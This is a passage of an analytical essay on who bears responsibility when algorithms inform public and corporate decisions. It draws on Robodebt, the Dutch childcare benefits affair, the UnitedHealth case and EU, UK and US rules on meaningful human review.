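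He considers having a human expert check each result and take responsibility for it, but thinks that if every machine could have such an expert, nobody would need the machine. However, a machine can be useful even when experts are available. A benefits office may use a model to choose which claims its caseworkers should examine, and the caseworkers can still take responsibility for what they decide.

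The argument also omits that an office can estimate how many claims its model will get wrong, even if it cannot predict which ones. In the earlier example, 15 of the 40 claims above the stricter threshold contained no overpayment. A manager who knows this and stops all 40 benefits has chosen to harm about 15 people, even if she can't name them. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they do not guarantee that a machine will avoid any particular error. The lack of a guarantee may excuse the manager for not foreseeing Anna's case, but not for using the model to stop all 40 benefits. Matthias himself accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling its lifts without warning buyers of the danger. The responsibility gap is more plausible when an AI agent does something that nobody had reason to test for.

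### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person can take the blame for a failure she could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring such aircraft rather than flying them by hand. One of them wrongly raised the nose, and the plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze. American news reports focused on the pilots. Yet Airbus had known that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, and the design of the controls kept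 each pilot from feeling how the other was moving them. Under American aviation rules, the pilot in command is still "the final authority", however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so some of the blame may be fair. She also describes a case in which operators escaped blame. The Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, but investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the public heard about it. Her evidence comes mainly from press coverage and accident reports, so it shows more about public opinion than about how courts assign liability.

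These arguments suggest that it is fair to blame a reviewer only if she knew the recommendation was wrong or had a reasonable way to find out. She must also have had time to check and real power to refuse. If Anna's caseworker has to clear 60 files today and a proper check of each takes 15 minutes, she would need 15 hours. If her manager punishes overrides, she has a formal right to refuse but little power to use it. In either case, much of the blame belongs to the manager. But a caseworker who has the bank statements, an hour to spare and the freedom to refuse is to blame if she signs without looking, even though the model made the mistake first.

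The same conditions apply to managers, but a manager who did not know how often the model was wrong is at fault for her ignorance if she chose not to measure the error rate.

### Feeling responsible

People do not always feel responsible in proportion to their control. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten emergencies, participants saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI disabled actions it considered unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. The right action was available in each of the first nine emergencies.

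People with only one available action felt much less responsible for crashes than the others. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they thought the developer was. The paper's summary describes the AI's share of responsibility as unchanged, but its results report a significant difference.

The researchers made the tenth flight crash regardless of what participants did, so that everyone would experience at least one failure. Participants who had a choice felt more responsible even though they had no control over that crash. Their ratings may also reflect earlier crashes that they could have prevented.

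Adding a second button to an approval screen may make a caseworker feel responsible without giving her much influence. Faas and colleagues call such options "pseudo-choices". Participants could always reject every action but did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions, probably because it would not have saved the drone. The experiment measured only how responsible people felt, which is weak evidence of how much blame they deserved.

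### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the people with the most control were far from individual cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) explains that Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the scheme averaged the income in people's tax records, often over a whole year.

Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaging her income over the year makes it look as if she earned A$500 every fortnight. Under an invented rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no income. She appears to owe A$2,600, although she reported everything correctly. The real scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty.

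She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some people never received the letter asking them to explain the difference, and the system averaged their income when they didn't reply. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging.

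There was no responsibility gap here, because the system followed fixed rules whose effects were easy to predict. Staff at the Department of Human Services designed it in late 2014. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. In February 2015 the social services minister, Scott Morrison, approved further work on the plan after receiving a document that said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to a cabinet committee in March left out averaging and said that no new law was necessary, and the committee approved it.

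Several people could have stopped the scheme later. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a false account of the earlier legal advice, and he reported that the system followed the law. Tribunal members ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. In 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the departments did not have the opinion finalised or act on it. The scheme ended in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

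In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement, gave the final figures: the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

Having a person sign off on each debt would probably not have prevented this. In 2015 the department ran a version in which staff handled the cases, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not respond. Before Robodebt, compliance officers had protected people by investigating. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for detailed pay records. They investigated about 20,000 files a year. The new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken them about 43 years. Proper review would therefore have helped mainly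 by making the scheme impossible on that scale, and the expected savings depended on avoiding that review.

Blame took much longer to settle. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials preparing the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions they made to the investigation could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient. SBS reports that a separate inquiry found that two former department heads and ten other public servants had breached the public service's code of conduct.

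The government announced refunds in 2020, and a court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021, without waiting for any of these findings. The Royal Commission's explanation was valuable in itself, and it also increased what the victims received. The Commission uncovered new evidence of what officials had known, which allowed the victims to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, the deliberate or reckless misuse of public power. In June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million, which Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* will be shared by about 125,000 people.

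### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch officials examined individual cases, but many families still suffered. The tax authority paid childcare benefits in advance and reclaimed them if it found a fault. From 2013 it used a model to score the risk that an application was wrong, and officials checked the applications with the highest scores. The model considered whether applicants had Dutch nationality, a practice the country's data protection authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory. The officials did not learn why a particular family had received a high score.

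They also worked under harsh rules. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €8,000, and a mother could prove that she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The authority could demand the entire €8,000 back. An official who checked her file carefully would have found that €500 was missing, so he could help her only if he had the power to reduce the demand.

The model was only part of the problem, because the tax authority also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to their customers. Parliament passed the benefits law, the tax authority designed the model and interpreted the law strictly, and the highest administrative court accepted that interpretation until October 2019. In 2017 one of the authority's legal advisers wrote that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but the authority did not follow her advice.

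A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the government later recognised many more. The cabinet accepted political responsibility by resigning in January 2021, although the same prime minister led the next government. Families did not get their money back through the resignation, or learn from it why the authority had picked them.

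### Did UnitedHealth's doctors decide?

A US lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth depends partly on whether doctors really made the coverage decisions. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, government-funded private health plans for older Americans. UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that the families of two patients who had died sued in 2023, alleging that the tool overrode physicians' decisions.

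UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide. But InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* reports that an investigation by the health news site STAT claimed managers had told clinical staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's projection. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff had almost no room for judgment. If it applied to the average, they could have given some patients longer stays only by giving others shorter ones.

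In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith proceed, as Becker's reported in *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. These claims concern whether the company kept its promises to its members, so the families do not have to prove that a particular doctor was to blame. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*.

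The case was still at an early stage that summer. In May the court set new deadlines for gathering evidence and for the families to request permission to sue on behalf of other members. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline.

Even if a doctor signed every denial, the doctors might not have made the decisions themselves. It would be more useful to know how often they departed from the projection, what they looked at before agreeing with it, and what happened to staff who missed the target.

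### A named person or the organisation?

One response to these problems is to name a person who must answer for each decision. Anna would know whom to ask for an explanation, and the caseworker would have a personal reason to read the bank statements. This can work if the caseworker has enough knowledge, time and power. Otherwise she is a moral crumple zone, blamed for mistakes she had little chance to prevent. Being named can also make her less willing to disagree with the model. Agreeing is safer for her if her office investigates overrides that go wrong but not mistakes she made by following the model.

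The alternative is to make the organisation pay for wrong decisions, whether a person or an algorithm made them. This would give it a reason to provide the time and information that a good reviewer needs. Suppose the benefits office owes €2,000 to anyone whose benefit it wrongly stops. It has flagged 40 claims, 25 of which each contain a €1,000 overpayment. It can stop all 40 benefits, or spend €100 per claim on careful checks that spare 12 of the 15 claimants who were not overpaid but miss three overpayments.

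| | No check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Money recovered | €25,000 | €22,000 |
| Cost of checking | €0 | €4,000 |
| Compensation if all victims receive it | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| Result for the office | −€5,000 | €12,000 |
| Compensation if one victim in five receives it | €6,000 | €1,200 |
| Result for the office | €19,000 | €16,800 |

The office gains by checking carefully if every victim receives compensation, but by not checking if only one in five does. Liability therefore works much better when the office has to find and pay its victims than when they have to come forward, especially if those who come forward are mostly people with money and education, as Huq expects of appeals.

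When a public body is held liable, it pays with taxpayers' money, so the officials responsible may hardly notice. The Australian government paid the Robodebt settlement, and the people who designed and defended the scheme did not have to contribute. Organisational liability is still the better basis for compensation, because a victim's loss is the same whether a caseworker, a manager or a model caused it. But individuals should also be blamed if they had the power to stop a system and either knew it was unlawful or ignored clear warnings.

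Finding those people requires records. If agencies published a justification before using an algorithm, as Green proposes, it would help show later who had known about its faults. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government publish plain explanations of automated decisions and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. It also wanted the law to state clearly that the public service commissioner can investigate former agency heads. The Commission reported more than eight years after the cabinet committee approved Robodebt, which is long enough for the people who ran a scheme to have left their jobs.

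## What the law requires of the human who decides

Anna receives compensation only after the office has stopped her benefit. Other laws are meant to prevent the mistake by involving a person in the decision. They differ on whether that person must have final authority and how much the person must do for the decision to count as their own.

### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way, as stopping a benefit clearly does. But an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view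 and contest the result, so a human may become involved only after the machine has decided.

In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a company could avoid Article 22 by leaving the last step to someone else. The German credit agency SCHUFA had given a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled in case C-634/21 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. If SCHUFA had won, it would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would not have been able to explain it.

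Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering decisions that a person had real power to change. On this reading, Article 22 would still apply to Anna's case if the score effectively settled it, even if a caseworker signed the decision. This resembles Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. But the judgment concerned a score from another company, so its application to an office that runs its own model is less clear.

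### Uber's reviewers

Dutch judges have looked more closely at what reviewers do. Several drivers sued Uber after it deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber replied that its software only flagged possible fraud, and that two members of a specialist team had to agree before Uber removed a driver. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It found that requiring two people to agree was not enough, because Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

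In a later, simpler case, the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations, as its French counterpart, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* (2026). Software had temporarily blocked drivers flagged for suspected fraud, and had blocked drivers with low ratings temporarily or permanently. The Dutch regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention", so it did not have to decide how much intervention would have been enough. Hennis (2026) adds in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that the fine also covered Uber's failure to tell drivers about the automated decisions. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved.

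Organisations have a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes EU guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement".

Article 22 may change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's digital laws (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). One would let a company automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) says the national governments' draft appeared to drop the change. The amendments still need Parliament's agreement, and EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, notes that the existing rules apply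 until then. In October 2026, Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026) still described Article 22 as the restriction in force.

### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The EU's AI Act sets separate rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that sort job applications, score people's credit or assess eligibility for public benefits, so the rules will probably cover the model in Anna's office. The rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

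Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), lists what the overseers must be able to do. The second column applies the list to Anna's caseworker.

| The overseer must be able to | In Anna's case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves oddly | The caseworker knows that the data have no field for other people's money |
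| Stay aware of automation bias | She knows that she may accept a score without checking it enough |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that 15 of every 40 flagged claims contain no overpayment |
| Disregard or override the output | She can keep paying Anna despite the score |
| Interrupt the system | She can stop it if it suddenly flags every claim |

None of these clauses requires the caseworker to examine Anna's claim, so the office could let the model's results take effect automatically while the caseworker watched for problems. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

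Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires some organisations to describe their oversight arrangements in an assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that an office could comply with Articles 14 and 26 and still make an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The caseworker might be well trained and free to override the score, yet let it settle every claim.

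### Can a court enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that courts can easily enforce the clause on automation bias. Awareness is a state of mind, and one decision rarely shows whether someone had it. If the caseworker approves the stop, she may have trusted the score too much, or she may have read Anna's bank statements and misunderstood them. Psychologists usually detect the bias through experiments with many decisions, which would be slow and expensive to repeat for a lawsuit. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time of each decision. If the records showed that the caseworker had approved 60 files in an hour, an expert could treat that pace as evidence of automation bias without knowing what she had been thinking.

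A court may also struggle to say what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In one example, a recruitment tool's supplier treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 percent. A reviewer who accepts the tool's selection may be deferring to the tool, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one candidate means little. She must follow EU discrimination law, which does not bind her to the supplier's threshold.

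The supplier bears this duty but controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while Anna's office decides how many files each caseworker gets and whether her manager punishes overrides. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 implicitly requires the office to address the bias too. They also worry that suppliers will just add a warning. This would probably achieve little, since the clinicians in the chest X-ray research followed wrong advice despite being warned. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a warning alone would not comply with the Act, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. They want the Act's technical standards to refer to current research, so that suppliers have to keep up with what works.

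Automation bias is the only bias the Act names, so a supplier worried about breaking the rule might encourage reviewers to reject too many recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have chosen to tolerate such errors to protect human autonomy. That may be reasonable for a decision like Anna's, but it could make results worse where the machine is more accurate than the reviewers, who already override it too often.

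### Britain's new rules

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, explains that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. They replace a general ban and its exceptions with permission subject to safeguards. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the person about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Parallel rules for the police and other law enforcement bodies, in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), came fully into force on the same day.

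Two restrictions remain, according to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator. Organisations need special grounds to automate decisions using sensitive data, such as health information. They also cannot rely on "recognised legitimate interest", a legal basis that covers the use of personal data for certain pre-approved public purposes. If Anna lived in Britain, the office could have a machine stop her income benefit without anyone reviewing the decision first. It would face stricter conditions for a disability benefit if the model used her medical records.

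A decision falls outside these rules if it involves a person in a meaningful way. The official text of Article 22A, in *Rights of the data subject*, says only that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. The ICO's draft guidance is more specific. A reviewer must:

- assess the decision at a point when she can still affect it
- be able to influence the outcome
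- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the relevant data and factors.

She has to do this for every decision. Checking a sample is not enough, because nobody reviews the rest, and helping to design the system does not count. If a caseworker hears Anna's appeal after the office has stopped her benefit, the appeal may provide the safeguard that the law requires, but the original decision is still automated.

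The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, published on 13 November 2026, still listed the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations that define particular kinds of review as meaningful or not. They could use this power to set a higher standard or to approve a weak one.

The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers using automated recruitment tools thought the tools only supported their decisions, but that many misjudged their own reviews. One employer's tool marked candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager's training required her to review all the scores, but she concentrated on the green candidates and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. As a result, the candidates whose scores most needed questioning were the least likely to have their answers read. The ICO considers these rejections automated,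 even though she clicked the button for each one.

Employers can either give every candidate a proper review or accept that they are making automated decisions and provide the safeguards. An employer that wrongly thinks it has human reviewers may do neither. The rejected candidate then gets no proper review and doesn't learn that she can ask for one.

### The duty to find out

British public bodies have an older duty, whether or not they use a machine, to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this duty in a case about Tameside council, near Manchester. The council's newly elected members wanted to abandon a plan to end selection in its schools, and in 1976 the education secretary ordered the council to carry it out. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him.

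A British official who relied entirely on Anna's score might fail on both counts. The right question is whether the €300 was her income, and the score doesn't show that. The official could easily find out by asking her what the money was for. But judges generally let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if the official's choice was unreasonable. A challenge based on the Tameside duty is therefore stronger against an office that never asks than against one that asks and misjudges the answer.

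The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants stronger protection. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the existing law on AI as "patchy and confused". *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's conclusion that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form her own objective view. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and enough time to act on that view.

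The committee also recommends requiring organisations to get approval before using systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people. Disclosure matters because Anna cannot challenge a score she doesn't know exists. These proposals are not law. Rijo (2026) notes in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models but had not introduced a dedicated bill more than two years later.

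### Warnings in Wisconsin, doctors in California

American law varies by state and subject. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS scores in *State v. Loomis*, it required that judges be warned in writing that the company behind COMPAS keeps its method secret, that the score describes groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether it treats minority defendants fairly. Judges must also be told that nobody had yet validated the tool for Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. A judge may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence.

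The judge keeps final authority under this rule, but the warnings give her little help in using it. She learns that the score may be unfair to minority defendants, but not whether it is wrong about the man in front of her. Requiring her to give reasons other than the score is a stronger safeguard, though a judge influenced by the score can usually find some.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, passed in 2024, allows health insurers to use AI to help review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified health professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. That person must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona passed a law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgment.

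California's law gives the reviewer the authority to decide and the evidence she needs to do so. It doesn't require a person to review approvals, so an insurer can still automate those. This resembles the modest version of individual justice, in which a person examines only refusals. But if an insurer gives its doctors two minutes for each refusal, they may open the records without considering them properly.

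California has also adopted privacy regulations that define human involvement in important decisions by businesses, which must comply from January 2027. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These requirements are similar to the ICO's. Other American proposals are much vaguer. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes bills that forbid businesses to rely "solely" on AI, require a human to be the "final" decision-maker, or require "oversight" or "meaningful review". A worker who takes calls from people after the system has refused them might satisfy some of these bills but not others.

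| Rule | Must a person make the decision? | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Do more than approve the result symbolically |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Usually not | Be able to understand, override and stop the system |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Usually not | Review the case before the decision takes effect, if it is to count as human |
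| *Tameside* | The case did not concern machines | Ask the right question and find out enough to answer it |
| *Loomis* | Yes | Receive the warnings and give reasons other than the score |
| California's insurance law | Yes, to refuse treatment as unnecessary | Consider the patient's own records and circumstances |

### Has anyone measured whether review works?

None of these courts or regulators measured how often human review changed the result. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's account of its procedure. The ICO came closest by looking at how managers used their tools, but it did not report how many low-scoring candidates the managers had advanced despite their scores.

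The EDPS's checklist would have organisations track how often staff override a system and how many errors they detect. DLA Piper notes that a very low override rate could mean that the system is excellent or that its reviewers trust it too much, so a regulator could not tell from the rate alone whether the reviewers were doing their job.

A regulator could learn more from an experiment. Suppose an employer's tool gives 500 candidates a red score. The regulator has the employer hide the score from hiring managers for a random 100 of them, and the managers invite six to an interview. They see the scores of the other 400 and invite none. At the same rate, they would have invited about 24 of the 400, so seeing the score probably led them to reject about 24 people they would otherwise have interviewed. This would be good evidence that the score was determining decisions that the employer attributed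 to its managers. It would not show that those 24 people deserved an interview, because their scores might have been accurate.
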